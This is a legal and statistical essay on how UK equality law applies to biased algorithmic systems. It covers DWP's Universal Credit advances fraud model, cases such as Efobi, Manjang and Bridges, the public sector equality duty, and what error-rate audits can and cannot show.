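In its July 2025 assessment, DWP considers and reasonably rejects two alternatives: doing nothing, and making every claimant prove all relevant circumstances before getting an advance. Face-to-face meetings for everyone would remove the gap in referrals but inconvenience all honest claimants, and they may not have worked very well. DWP says that every advance required such a meeting before the pandemic, yet it found its 97,780 suspected cases during that period.

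The government asks departments to list the alternatives they considered in its transparency register. DWP answered in its December 2025 entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that its other fraud controls are "complementary rather than alternatives to the tool". That answer does not explain why those controls would be inadequate without the model, or why the model has to work as it does.

A higher threshold is an obvious option. DWP must know roughly how many of the 7,000 rejected requests scored only just above the current threshold, and could calculate how much fraud a higher one would miss and how many honest people it would spare. DWP could also retrain the model without age, or without whichever other inputs cause the gap for older people. Retraining might even catch more fraud, because referrals of people aged 55 to 65 are correct only 0.58 times as often as referrals of people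 aged 35 to 44, so officials' time may be better spent on younger claimants. A group with a low average can still include some very reliable referrals, but a test on past requests would show whether retraining caught more fraud.

DWP could also change what happens after a referral. It could immediately pay part of the advance, enough for a week's food, and hold back the rest until a caseworker had read the file. Some fraudsters would keep the first part, but honest claimants would have something to live on. Or caseworkers could check the government's own records before asking anyone for documents. DWP may have good reasons for rejecting these ideas, but it has not published those reasons.

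Under *Naeem*, a court could also ask whether DWP should have retrained the model sooner. In early 2024, DWP had an analysis showing disparities by age and nationality, and in July 2025 it was still promising to retrain the model.

The department has shown that it had a legitimate aim and that the model helps to achieve it. The benefits may also outweigh the harm, if long delays are rare. But the department has not shown that the gaps for older people and foreign nationals were reasonably necessary. Because it bears the burden of proof, it would probably lose on that point in court if it had no better evidence than what it has published.

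### What the critics want

In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. Section 19 is less strict, because it lets a deployer justify a disparity. The Public Law Project had earlier said that the model "discriminated against" older people, disabled people and certain nationalities, but evidence of a disparity alone can't prove discrimination. The 2024–25 figures for people who report an illness suggest the opposite of the claim about disabled people, although some disabled people may not report an illness.

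The critics have a stronger case about secrecy. In evidence to MPs that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International argued that DWP "may have effectively created algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination". The department withholds 17 fields of its transparency record, including how often it uses the model, because it says the details could help criminals. That may be true of the inputs, but it is hard to see how a fraudster would benefit from knowing the referral rate and precision for each group when the ratios between groups are already public.

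MPs have had little success in getting these figures. In *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. In October 2026 the minister avoided the question and gave none of the figures, replying that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That reply is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to caseworkers and not to fraud investigators.

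The next model could affect many more people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing AI to choose existing claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. Staff make all the decisions, and agents interview claimants and ask them for evidence. Big Brother Watch expects the programme to reach more than two million people by the end of the decade. Before using the model widely, DWP should test it against random selection and at several thresholds, and count how many honest people it selects for review in each group, including each large nationality group.

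## Who must prove discrimination, and who must test for it in advance?

A court would consider the gaps in DWP's justification only after a claimant had shown that the advances model disadvantaged her group, and few claimants have the figures to show this. Whether the figures exist depends partly on who runs the system, because public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality before they use one and most private companies do not.

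### The burden of proof

Section 136 of the Equality Act splits the burden of proof between claimant and defendant. If there are facts from which a court could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that the defendant broke the Act, the court must rule against the defendant unless the defendant shows that it did not break the Act. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi*, Lord Leggatt (2021) explained how much a claimant must prove before the burden shifts to the defendant.

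The UK Supreme Court has unanimously held that claimants under section 136 of the Equality Act must still show that the facts they rely on are more likely than not to be true. The court then considers all the evidence, including the defendant's, but ignores the defendant's explanation for what it did. The case was brought by Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, who applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail between 2011 and 2015. He got none of them and claimed direct race discrimination. He argued unsuccessfully that claimants no longer had anything to prove, because older statutes had shifted the burden where "the complainant proves facts", while section 136 says only "if there are facts".

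Lord Leggatt said the burden is divided this way because the employer, which alone knows why it rejected someone, should have to explain itself but should not have to disprove a mere assertion. Mr Efobi had no evidence about the race of the people who got the jobs. Even if they had all been white and the recruiters had known he was black, that would have shown only that discrimination was possible.

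A claimant alleging indirect discrimination must prove different facts, because the deployer's reasons do not matter at the first stage. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Dziedziak v Future Electronics* (2012) that she must establish the provision, criterion or practice (PCP), the disadvantage to her group and her own disadvantage. Under *Essop*, she does not have to explain why the PCP disadvantages her group. Section 19 then always places the burden of justification on the deployer. If the evidence on whether the fraud tool is necessary is evenly balanced, the public body loses.

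The distinction between facts and explanations also affects when the public body can use its evidence. In one case that Leggatt discusses, a manager had treated a worker abruptly, and the employer could show at the first stage that he was abrupt with everyone. By analogy, the public body could answer the claimant's statistics at the first stage with an audit that found equal error rates, but it could not argue until the second stage that it needs the tool to catch fraud.

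### When a claimant knows only her own result

An honest woman in group B knows that her payment was late. She may not know that a tool flagged her, and her caseworker may not know either, because DWP hides the tool's involvement from caseworkers. She does not know that the tool wrongly flags 10% of honest people in her group and 5% in the other.

She would find it very hard to learn this by asking around. If a charity surveyed 40 honest claimants from each group, it could expect to find that the tool had flagged about four in group B and two in group A, too few to prove a difference. To have a four in five chance of detecting the gap, it would need to survey about 435 honest claimants from each group and have a way to tell which late payments the tool had caused.

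She could ask the public body for the figures under freedom of information law, although it might refuse, as DWP did at first. A private company has no such obligation. Data protection law gives her a right to her own data, but not to a comparison between groups. Until 2014, the Equality Act also had a procedure for sending questions to a potential defendant, and a court could hold silence or evasive answers against the defendant, but Parliament repealed it. She can still write and ask, and once she has started a claim she can seek an order for relevant documents, but the order won't get her an audit if nobody carried one out.

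*Efobi* gives claimants only limited help when evidence is missing. Royal Mail called two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but nobody who had actually rejected Mr Efobi. Leggatt held that tribunals may use common sense in deciding what to infer from a witness's absence, and that this tribunal was entitled to infer nothing. He did not think a defendant could reasonably be expected to call someone just in case they remembered something useful to the other side. A deployer that had never measured its error rates could make a similar argument. A deployer that had measured them and withheld the results would be in a weaker position, because the court would know that the evidence existed. The case note *Efobi v Royal Mail Group* suggests that the result might have been different if the court had addressed the wider question of what evidence judges should consider at the first stage.

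An older European ruling is more useful against an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under criteria that its staff could not see, and women earned less on average than men. The European Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove its pay system did not discriminate. British courts could apply the same reasoning to a model that nobody outside the organisation can inspect. But the women in *Danfoss* had average pay figures for both sexes, so the ruling would not help someone who had only her own result.

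### Manjang and the failed face checks

The best-known British claim about unequal errors in workplace AI, brought by Pa Edrissa Manjang, ended without a judgment. Manjang, who is Black, was a courier for Uber Eats. Its app sometimes required couriers to photograph themselves so that software could check who was using the account. Edwin Coe's *Uber’s Artificial intelligence vs the Equality Act 2010* reports that Uber dismissed him after he failed these checks, although he had asked for a person to review the images. Imran Javaid Raja, a private hire driver, also lost his work after failed checks. Uber reported him to Transport for London, which revoked his licences.

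Two unions filed claims at the Central London Employment Tribunal, with support from the EHRC, the equality regulator. They alleged that the software was worse at recognising people with darker skin. Uber replied that the check protected users by helping to ensure that the right person was driving.

The software failed to recognise the right person, which is the opposite of a false match in a police search. An audit would therefore have to compare how often it rejected genuine couriers in each group. Edwin Coe gives failure rates of 20.8% for darker-skinned women, 6% for darker-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned men. These are the same as the results for Microsoft's software in *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of how well programs guessed a person's *sex* from a photograph. The results gave Mr Manjang good reason to suspect software from the same company,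 but they did not measure how often Uber's check rejected Black couriers, which Uber was far better placed to count than he was.

In March 2024 the EHRC announced that Uber had settled with Mr Manjang, who was working for Uber Eats again. Uber maintained that automated face verification was not the reason he had lost access to his account. Because the case settled, the tribunal did not decide whether the check failed more often for Black couriers or whether the software caused his dismissal. It also did not decide how much statistical evidence a courier needs before the burden of proof shifts, or whether Uber could have justified the check. Uber's aim was plainly legitimate, so justification would probably have depended on how reliably a person reviewed failed checks before anyone lost their work.

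### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Act requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. According to the official *Explanatory Notes*, this public sector equality duty also applies to private bodies when they exercise public functions. A company that runs a prison would have to comply in that work, but not in its other business. A company that only sells software to a police force would not normally have the duty, but the force still would.

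The duty to have "due regard" concerns how an authority makes a decision, so one that has properly considered the harm to a group can still go ahead. The courts expect an authority to consider equality rigorously and with an open mind before it commits itself, and to keep doing so afterwards. It cannot delegate the duty to a supplier.

People enforce the duty through judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. A breach does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, and Shelter's *Public sector equality duty under the Equality Act 2010* warns that it may not invalidate what the authority has done. But the duty helps a claimant who has no statistics, because she does not have to prove that error rates differ between groups. She can win by showing that the authority did not make reasonable efforts to find out.

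An authority can also fail in this duty by misunderstanding its own results. It is hard to see how DWP could have due regard to race discrimination when it did not realise that its nationality figures were about race.

### Bridges: a duty to find out

The Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, objected to the force's cameras, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The High Court had rejected his equality argument, partly because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the duty is meant to make the authority look for such evidence.

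The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court did not think this was enough, because officers also make mistakes and the force could learn nothing about the software from the check. The manufacturer would not reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not relieve the force of its own duty.

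South Wales Police had counted the sex and ethnic group of the people who triggered alerts. But the system automatically deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew how many people from each group had walked past the cameras. Without that number, the force could not calculate a false positive rate. In the fraud example, this would be like knowing that the tool wrongly flagged 380 honest people in group A and 190 in group B without knowing how many honest people were in either group.

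The court held that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. It accepted that the duty requires only reasonable steps to find out what the authority does not yet know.

The court found that the force had not inquired properly. It did not find that the force had discriminated indirectly or that the software was biased, and Mr Bridges did not have to show that it was. A force could breach the duty even if its software was fair. It could also commission a good test, discover a large gap, consider the result carefully, and still lose a section 19 claim because it could not justify the gap. The police already knew from testing that their national database search was biased, so the question there would be how seriously they considered the results before they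 lowered the threshold again.

### Thompson and Carlo: a narrower challenge

In April 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition in *R (Thompson and Carlo)*, but the claimants had not asked it to decide whether the technology discriminated. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge had matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the police watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Mr Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had avoided some protests because of the cameras.

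They first challenged the policy in force on the day of the stop. The Metropolitan Police replaced it in September 2024, and the claimants withdrew that part of the case in return for their costs and a payment to Mr Thompson. As in *Manjang*, the settlement meant no court ruled on what had happened to him. His stop would have been a weak test of racial bias anyway, because software with identical error rates for every group might still confuse two brothers.

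The claimants then argued that the new policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a policy that interferes with privacy, expression or assembly must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey found that the new policy was clear enough because it limited where officers could use the cameras, who could authorise that use and who could be on a watchlist.

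Holgate and Farbey recorded that the claimants raised no issue about proportionality or the public sector equality duty, although their barrister suggested that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the legal test, but said the risk was "no more than faintly asserted". The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) confirms that these concerns never became a separate legal challenge. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, calls this a missed opportunity.

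The accuracy figures in the judgment therefore do not amount to a finding that the system is fair. A 2023 laboratory test produced one false match per 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000. A police witness said that the test showed no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody disputed this, and the lawyers did not refer the judges to the text of the test report. In live use, the system produced 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. That is a small number for a large operation, but the judgment does not break it down by race, and 12 people are far too few to show that the error rates are equal.

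The case also suggests that judicial review is a poor place for an argument about error rates. The claimants' expert had calculated that police could put cameras in 85% of London under one part of the policy. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit his reports, because judicial review is about points of law and rarely needs expert evidence. A person with a section 19 claim about policing or benefits can instead sue in the county court, or the sheriff court in Scotland, where the judge hears evidence and decides the facts. Under Part 9 of the Act, a sheriff must normally appoint an assessor, a specialist who sits with the court as an adviser, and the county court has a similar rule.

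Mr Thompson said he would seek to appeal. Big Brother Watch supported him and was asking the public to help pay for the appeal. By early December 2026, no decision on permission to appeal had been reported, and the Court of Appeal had not ruled.

### What private deployers must do

A private deployer has no general duty under the Equality Act to test its software. A shop that uses face matching can wait until someone sues. That is risky, because a shop that has never measured the errors will struggle to justify them. But if a lack of figures prevents claimants from reaching the stage where the shop must justify the errors, the shop may benefit from not testing. This is the main gap in the current law, and *Bridges* fills it only for public functions.

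Data protection law partly makes up for this, and applies to companies as well as public bodies. Organisations must process personal data fairly, and must assess the risks in advance if their plans are likely to put people's rights at high risk. When Mr Manjang brought his claim, Article 22 of the UK GDPR also severely restricted decisions made without human intervention, as Edwin Coe noted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that restriction for most personal data, but organisations must still tell people about significant decisions made this way and let them challenge the decision, put their side and get a human to intervene. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation should not be able to avoid them by having an official approve every flag without reading the file.

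These rights would have suited Mr Manjang, who wanted someone to look at his photographs. They do less for couriers as a group, because a reviewer can correct individual mistakes without anyone noticing that most of the corrections are for Black couriers.

In its AI guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, advises organisations to check for bias against groups, but warns that complying with data protection law does not guarantee compliance with the Equality Act. When it audited AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some inferred applicants' sex and ethnic origin from details such as their names. The ICO objected because these inferences are often wrong and applicants may not know about them. A company that wants to audit its error rates would do better to ask people for this information and explain why it needs it. Under the EHRC's guidance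 for public bodies, the equality duty covers AI they buy as well as AI they build.

### Remedies when nobody intended to discriminate

Most AI systems that discriminate indirectly will do so unintentionally. Under section 124, an employment tribunal can declare the parties' rights, make recommendations and order compensation, but if the discrimination was unintentional, it must consider the first two before ordering compensation.

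In *Wisbey* (2021), a police officer argued that this extra step made the remedy too weak. His force had taken him off firearms duties because he had defective colour vision, which is far more common in men. The Court of Appeal agreed with the force that the step does not restrict compensation, so a tribunal can still award it, including for hurt feelings.

Intention here means more than hostility. In *J H Walker Ltd v Hussain* (1996), a company had banned holidays during its busy months and disciplined Muslim workers who took a day off for Eid. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a tribunal could infer an intention to discriminate if an employer knew what effect its rule would have and wanted that effect. A deployer that keeps using a system after an audit reveals a gap in error rates knows about the effect, though it would usually deny wanting it. The audit could therefore weaken its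 claim that the discrimination was unintentional, but without an audit the deployer would find it harder to justify using the system.

A successful claim may do little for anyone but the claimant. Since 2015, tribunals have been able to recommend only steps that reduce the harm to the claimant. A tribunal could recommend that Uber check one courier's identity by other means, but not that it replace the software for everyone. The county court can order a defendant to stop an unlawful practice, but a claimant there must sue within six months unless the court allows more time, and may have to pay the other side's costs if she loses. For a woman whose benefit arrived a week late, the likely damages may not be worth that risk.

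### The powers of the equality regulator

The EHRC can act where individuals lack money or evidence. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can help people bring claims, as it did for Mr Manjang, and intervene in other people's cases, as it did in *Thompson and Carlo*. It can also bring judicial reviews in its own name.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can use its investigative powers to obtain the error-rate figures that claimants lack. If it suspects that an organisation has broken the Act, it can open a formal investigation and demand documents and other information. If it finds a breach, it can issue an unlawful act notice and require a plan to fix it, which it can enforce in court. It can accept a binding agreement instead, or ask a court for an order to prevent unlawful acts.

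The commission can assess how well a public body has complied with the equality duty without first suspecting discrimination, and can issue a compliance notice if the body has fallen short. In 2020 it used this power to find that the Home Office had breached the duty when it developed its "hostile environment" immigration policies. It could assess DWP's advances model or the police database search in the same way.

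The EHRC cannot fine anyone for discrimination, and it must choose among many possible cases. It is unlikely to notice a private company's biased but obscure system unless someone complains, and people seldom do because they cannot see the system's error rate.

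## What can an error-rate audit not settle?

Suppose the EHRC investigates the fraud tool and obtains a full audit, confirming that it wrongly flags 10% of honest people in group B and 5% in group A. A claimant would then have most of the figures she lacked. But a court could accept every number in the audit and still not know whether the public body had broken the law. That also depends on judgements that no measurement can supply, and on facts that the audit assumes, above all who was really honest.

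### The audit and the legal test side by side

| Element of the test | What an audit can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provision, criterion or practice | How the tool performs at a given threshold, with or without human review | Which part of the process the court should test |
| Particular disadvantage | The size of the gap, and how easily chance could produce it | Which groups and measure to compare, and whether the gap is large enough |
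| The claimant's own disadvantage | Whether the tool flagged her | Whether the flag caused her loss |
| Legitimate aim | Almost nothing | What the body was trying to achieve, and whether the law accepts it |
| Rational connection | How much more fraud the tool finds than random checks | Whether the model predicts the thing the aim is about |
| Reasonable necessity | How many frauds and wrongful flags another model or threshold would produce | How much missed fraud or extra cost the body should accept |
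| Balance of harm and benefit | How many people the tool harms in each group | How serious the harm is, and whether the benefit outweighs it |

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software under EU law, divides the work in the same way. It says that a system can look fair on a chosen measure and still discriminate, but that the measures are valuable for finding risks.

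The last two rows matter most in practice. An audit can establish that the first increase in the fraud tool's threshold would spare 247 honest people a delay and let 50 more frauds through. Two auditors could agree on both figures and still disagree, without either being mistaken, about whether the body should raise the threshold. That depends partly on how bad it is to go a week without income, which a judge has to decide.

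### How biased records can hide a gap

To count a tool's mistakes, an auditor needs to know the right answer for each person. Computer scientists call the recorded answers labels. The running example assumes we know who was honest, but a real public body has only its officials' conclusions.

Suppose 100 of the 190 honest people flagged in group B cannot produce the foreign documents that officials ask for, and the officials record those 100 as fraudsters. The auditor then works from the last column of this table.

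| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Honest | 7,600 | 1,900 | 1,800 |
| Honest and flagged | 380 | 190 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Precision | 46% | 30% | 67% |

The audit would find that false positive rates were equal, that flags were more reliable in group B and that fraud was twice as common there. The officials' mistakes would therefore hide the disadvantage and give the body an apparent justification for flagging more of group B. They would not change the selection rates of 8.75% and 13.5%, because an auditor can calculate those without knowing who was honest. This is a good reason to report selection rates even when they are not the best measure of the harm.

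*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its past admissions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the earlier selectors had done so. An auditor who treated the selectors' choices as correct would have found few errors in a program that copied them.

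The label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Cost had looked like a good substitute for illness by some measures of accuracy.

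Collecting more data about a disadvantaged group may not help if its labels are wrong. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data in seven datasets by removing members of the disadvantaged group or changing their good outcomes to bad ones. Removing people harmed fairness less than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels did far more harm, especially when other variables revealed who belonged to the group. The team could measure this because it had kept undamaged records for testing, which a public body normally doesn't have.

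Software can sometimes find suspicious labels without having the correct labels for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested one such method on images and recommends treating its results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong.

This problem affects some audits much more than others. When the National Physical Laboratory tested face-matching software, it knew who each volunteer was, so it could tell a true match from a false one. Its tests had other weaknesses, but they didn't depend on an official's opinion about the right answer, as audits of fraud models nearly always do.

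### Outcomes that nobody checked

Labels may also be missing. If officials investigate only the people whom the fraud tool flags, they do not learn which of the other 9,030 committed fraud. An auditor who assumed they were all honest would conclude that the tool caught every fraud, when it misses 100 of the 500.

The false positive rates would hardly change, at 4.9% in group A (380 out of 7,680) and 9.9% in group B (190 out of 1,920), because 100 hidden fraudsters make little difference to a total of 9,600. A claimant could therefore rely on the gap. But the body could not rely on its claim to catch nearly all fraud, and neither side could easily compare the tool with an alternative. Another model would flag some people whom the current tool did not flag, and nobody knows whether they were honest.

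In other systems, the missing outcomes are the ones a claimant needs. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that an organisation that blocks a suspicious transaction may never find out whether it was genuine, and so can't measure its false positive rate. The paper advises dealing with this before trying to guarantee fairness. Lenders have the same difficulty with rejected applicants, who never get the chance to repay. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) says that lenders often estimate whether those applicants would have repaid, and that tests that leave them out can be highly misleading about fairness.

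Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that missing outcomes can lead to wrong findings about less discriminatory alternatives. But if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal selection rates, their method can sometimes identify an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. A claimant with such a result would have a strong argument on necessity.

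A simpler remedy is to investigate some unflagged people at random, without holding up their payments. This takes a large sample, because few of them are fraudsters. If officials checked 200 unflagged people in each group, they would expect to find only about two frauds in each.

### How wrong would the records have to be?

An auditor who cannot correct the labels can at least test how much the result depends on them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending. Researchers had judged COMPAS by whether people were rearrested, but many offences never lead to an arrest, and the police may be more likely to catch offenders of one race than another.

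Fogliato and colleagues supposed that Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, contrary to the popular view that the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates merely reflected a higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants. Their assumption would mean that 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Under most assumptions about how COMPAS had scored these people, the gaps became larger than the recorded ones.

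COMPAS had also seemed well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same risk for either race. But if as few as 20 white reoffenders, all at the eighth of its ten score levels, had gone uncaught, a standard statistical test that counted them would have rejected that conclusion. Conversely, a score that looked clearly miscalibrated by race on data from Pennsylvania could have been well calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

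The same exercise would help with the fraud tool. The faulty records show a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, and they list 180 of the flagged people in group B as fraudsters. If 45 of those 180 were honest, the false positive rate in B would be 7.3%. If 100 were honest, it would be 10%. The court can then focus on how often officials wrongly refuse people in group B. A second official could provide evidence on that by re-examining a sample of the refusals.

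### Conditional demographic disparity

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) proposes a statistical measure for EU discrimination cases that uses only the decisions, without labels, so it works when nobody knows which decisions were correct.

Demographic disparity exists when a protected group makes up a larger share of the people a decision disadvantages than of everyone else. The fraud tool produces such a disparity, because Group B makes up 27.8% of the people it flags (270 out of 970) and 19.2% of those it doesn't (1,730 out of 9,030).

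Wachter and colleagues find that European judges have often, in effect, applied a stricter test, asking whether the protected group makes up a majority of the disadvantaged people. That worked fairly well for women, who are about half the population, but it fails to protect minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees treated all 10 black employees badly, it could pass this test by treating 10 white employees badly too.

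*Conditional* demographic disparity makes the comparison among people who share some relevant attribute R:

D_R > A_R

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In figures for six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Adjusting for department changed those shares to 42% and 40%, which removed the apparent bias against women.

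The result depends on which attribute the auditor picks. Suppose, as before, that 10% of group A and 25% of group B moved house in the past year, and that the tool's flags divide up like this:

| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | B's share of those flagged | B's share of those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 298 of 800 | 186 of 500 | 38% | 38% |
| Did not move | 402 of 7,200 | 84 of 1,500 | 17% | 17% |
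| Everyone | 700 of 8,000 | 270 of 2,000 | 28% | 19% |

The disparity disappears when people who moved and people who didn't are looked at separately. Overall, honest people in B are still twice as likely to have their payments held up, and the table shows only that this happens because the tool penalises people who move. The body could wrongly present the table as proof that group membership makes no difference. If moving house is a poor sign of fraud, adjusting for it removes from the comparison the disadvantage the claimant is complaining about.

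The stage at which the gap is adjusted matters in British law. In *Naeem* there was no pay gap among chaplains hired since 2002, yet the Supreme Court required a comparison of all the chaplains. A British court should therefore look at the unadjusted gap when it considers disadvantage, and at the adjusted gap when it considers justification, where the body has to defend the attribute it chose.

Wachter and colleagues accept most of these limits. They say that only judges can decide which attributes to adjust for, how much disparity is too much and whether it is justified. They want the measure to describe the size of a gap without setting a pass mark. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tested the measure and a bias-reduction method on three well-known datasets in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. The bias-reduction method performed differently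 on each dataset, and they concluded that legal fairness depends on the case and its justification.

### True differences and estimation errors

Sargeant and Magnusson designed their measure, conditional estimation parity, for UK law. It separates a real difference in risk between groups from a difference that the model has introduced. For each person, the estimation error ε is the model's estimated probability minus the true one:

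ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here y is the outcome, such as fraud, x is the information the model has about the person, and x_true is everything that really affects the risk. Parity requires

E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

where E means the average, x_p is the protected characteristic and x_l stands for legitimate features such as income. In words, among people with the same legitimate features, the model's average error should be the same in every protected group.

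Suppose that among such people the true chance of fraud is 5% in group C and 10% in group D. A model that estimates 5% and 10% satisfies the measure, although it rates D as riskier. A model that estimates 5% and 14% fails it, because only five points of the nine-point gap are a true difference and the other four are an error that raises D's scores. Sargeant and Magnusson hold the model's developer legally responsible for the error, while the true difference may be legitimate.

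This suits the justification stage better than a plain comparison of outcomes, because a court will want to know how much of a gap comes from poor modelling. But as Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge, nobody observes the true probabilities. A claimant either commits fraud or doesn't, and no record shows that her chance of doing so was 10%.

This is less of an obstacle for a whole group, because if the records are right, the share of people recorded as committing fraud is a good estimate of the group's average probability. But the records may be wrong. In the example with the missing documents, officials record 10% of group B as fraudulent when the true figure is 5%. A model that estimates an average of 10% would appear to have no error, although half of its estimate is error. Sargeant and Magnusson propose a further check for outcomes that are poor stand-ins for the real one, but using that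 check also requires knowing the true probability.

The true difference is partly a legal idea. In the Finnish credit case, Sargeant and Magnusson infer an estimation error from the tribunal's view that no legitimate difference in creditworthiness existed between Finnish and Swedish speakers, so the baseline came from the tribunal rather than the data. Somebody must also decide which features are legitimate. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that a postcode is legitimate for pricing flood insurance but not for university admissions. A court can use the measure to help apply such decisions, but not to make them.

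### Why the law is not a decision tree

Weerts and colleagues doubt that any single measure could establish compliance. The value a fairness measure must have to satisfy the law usually depends on the case. They argue that this is inevitable, because judges reason about the whole situation instead of following a tree of rules and exceptions that a programmer could copy. Judges' view of which people are in a similar position can also change.

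They also argue that every measure contains a moral assumption. Requiring equal selection rates assumes that the recorded outcomes should not determine who gets a benefit or burden. Requiring equal error rates treats those outcomes as a fair baseline, even if past injustice shaped them. Choosing a measure therefore decides part of the dispute in advance.

A system may even reach a perfect score by getting worse. The body could equalise the fraud tool's false positive rates at 10% by wrongly flagging another 380 honest people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Weerts and colleagues note that some fairness software equalises groups by making one of them worse off, whereas the EU court has required employers to extend a benefit to the disadvantaged group instead of withdrawing it from the others.

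They stress that the EU court rarely relies on statistics, but this part of their argument applies less well in Britain, because statistics were central in *Essop* and *Seymour-Smith*.

### The case for fixed measures

Engineers may reasonably object that "it depends" doesn't help them, because they have to choose a threshold before anyone sues. A regulator also can't hold a trial for each of hundreds of systems. Ceccon and colleagues complain that recent AI rules require efforts against bias without defining what is enough, which creates legal risk for people trying to comply. Wachter and colleagues add that flexibility can favour would-be discriminators, who can pick whichever measure makes their system look best.

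These are good arguments for standardising what deployers measure, but weaker ones for setting a score that makes a system lawful. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) observe in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that machine-learning researchers have given the American four-fifths rule far more weight than it has in law. DWP made up its own rule for its advances model and used it to rate the results for couples as "good" despite their low precision.

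A fixed limit could still be useful for flagging gaps that need explaining. A regulator might require every deployer to report the same few rates, and to explain any case where one group's false positive rate was more than 1.25 times another's. Engineers would know what to calculate, and officials could check that they had done it. The regulator would then ask whether the flagged gap was justified, though people could still bring claims over smaller gaps. The regulator would have to allow for small samples, because otherwise many of the flagged gaps would be due to chance.

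A court may ask a deployer to explain itself without first seeing an audit. Weerts and colleagues describe a Dutch student who complained in 2022 that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, seemingly because of her dark skin. In an interim ruling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that her experience and research on similar software were enough to make the university answer the claim. An audit of the software itself would then have been some of the most useful evidence the university could produce.

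### What an audit report should contain

The elements of section 19 suggest what a court or tribunal would need from an audit report. The auditor should not declare the system "fair" or "proportionate", since that is for the judge to decide. The report should instead set out:

- The version of the tool, the threshold, the dates and what happens after a flag. If officials review flags before acting, the report should give results from before and after their review.
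- The pool for comparison, with the number of people behind every percentage and the number whose protected characteristics are unknown.
- Both selection rates and error rates for each group, with the range that chance allows. If there are too few people to tell, the auditor should call the result inconclusive.
- Who decided which flags were correct, on what evidence, and whether they knew about the flag. The auditor should also state which outcomes nobody checked, and how many wrong labels would overturn the main finding.
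- The gap before any adjustment, followed by the adjusted gap and a reason for each attribute used.
- What happened to the people wrongly flagged in each group, including the longest delays and not just the typical one.
- The alternatives that the deployer tried, including ones without a model, with the frauds caught, the honest people flagged and the cost of each.
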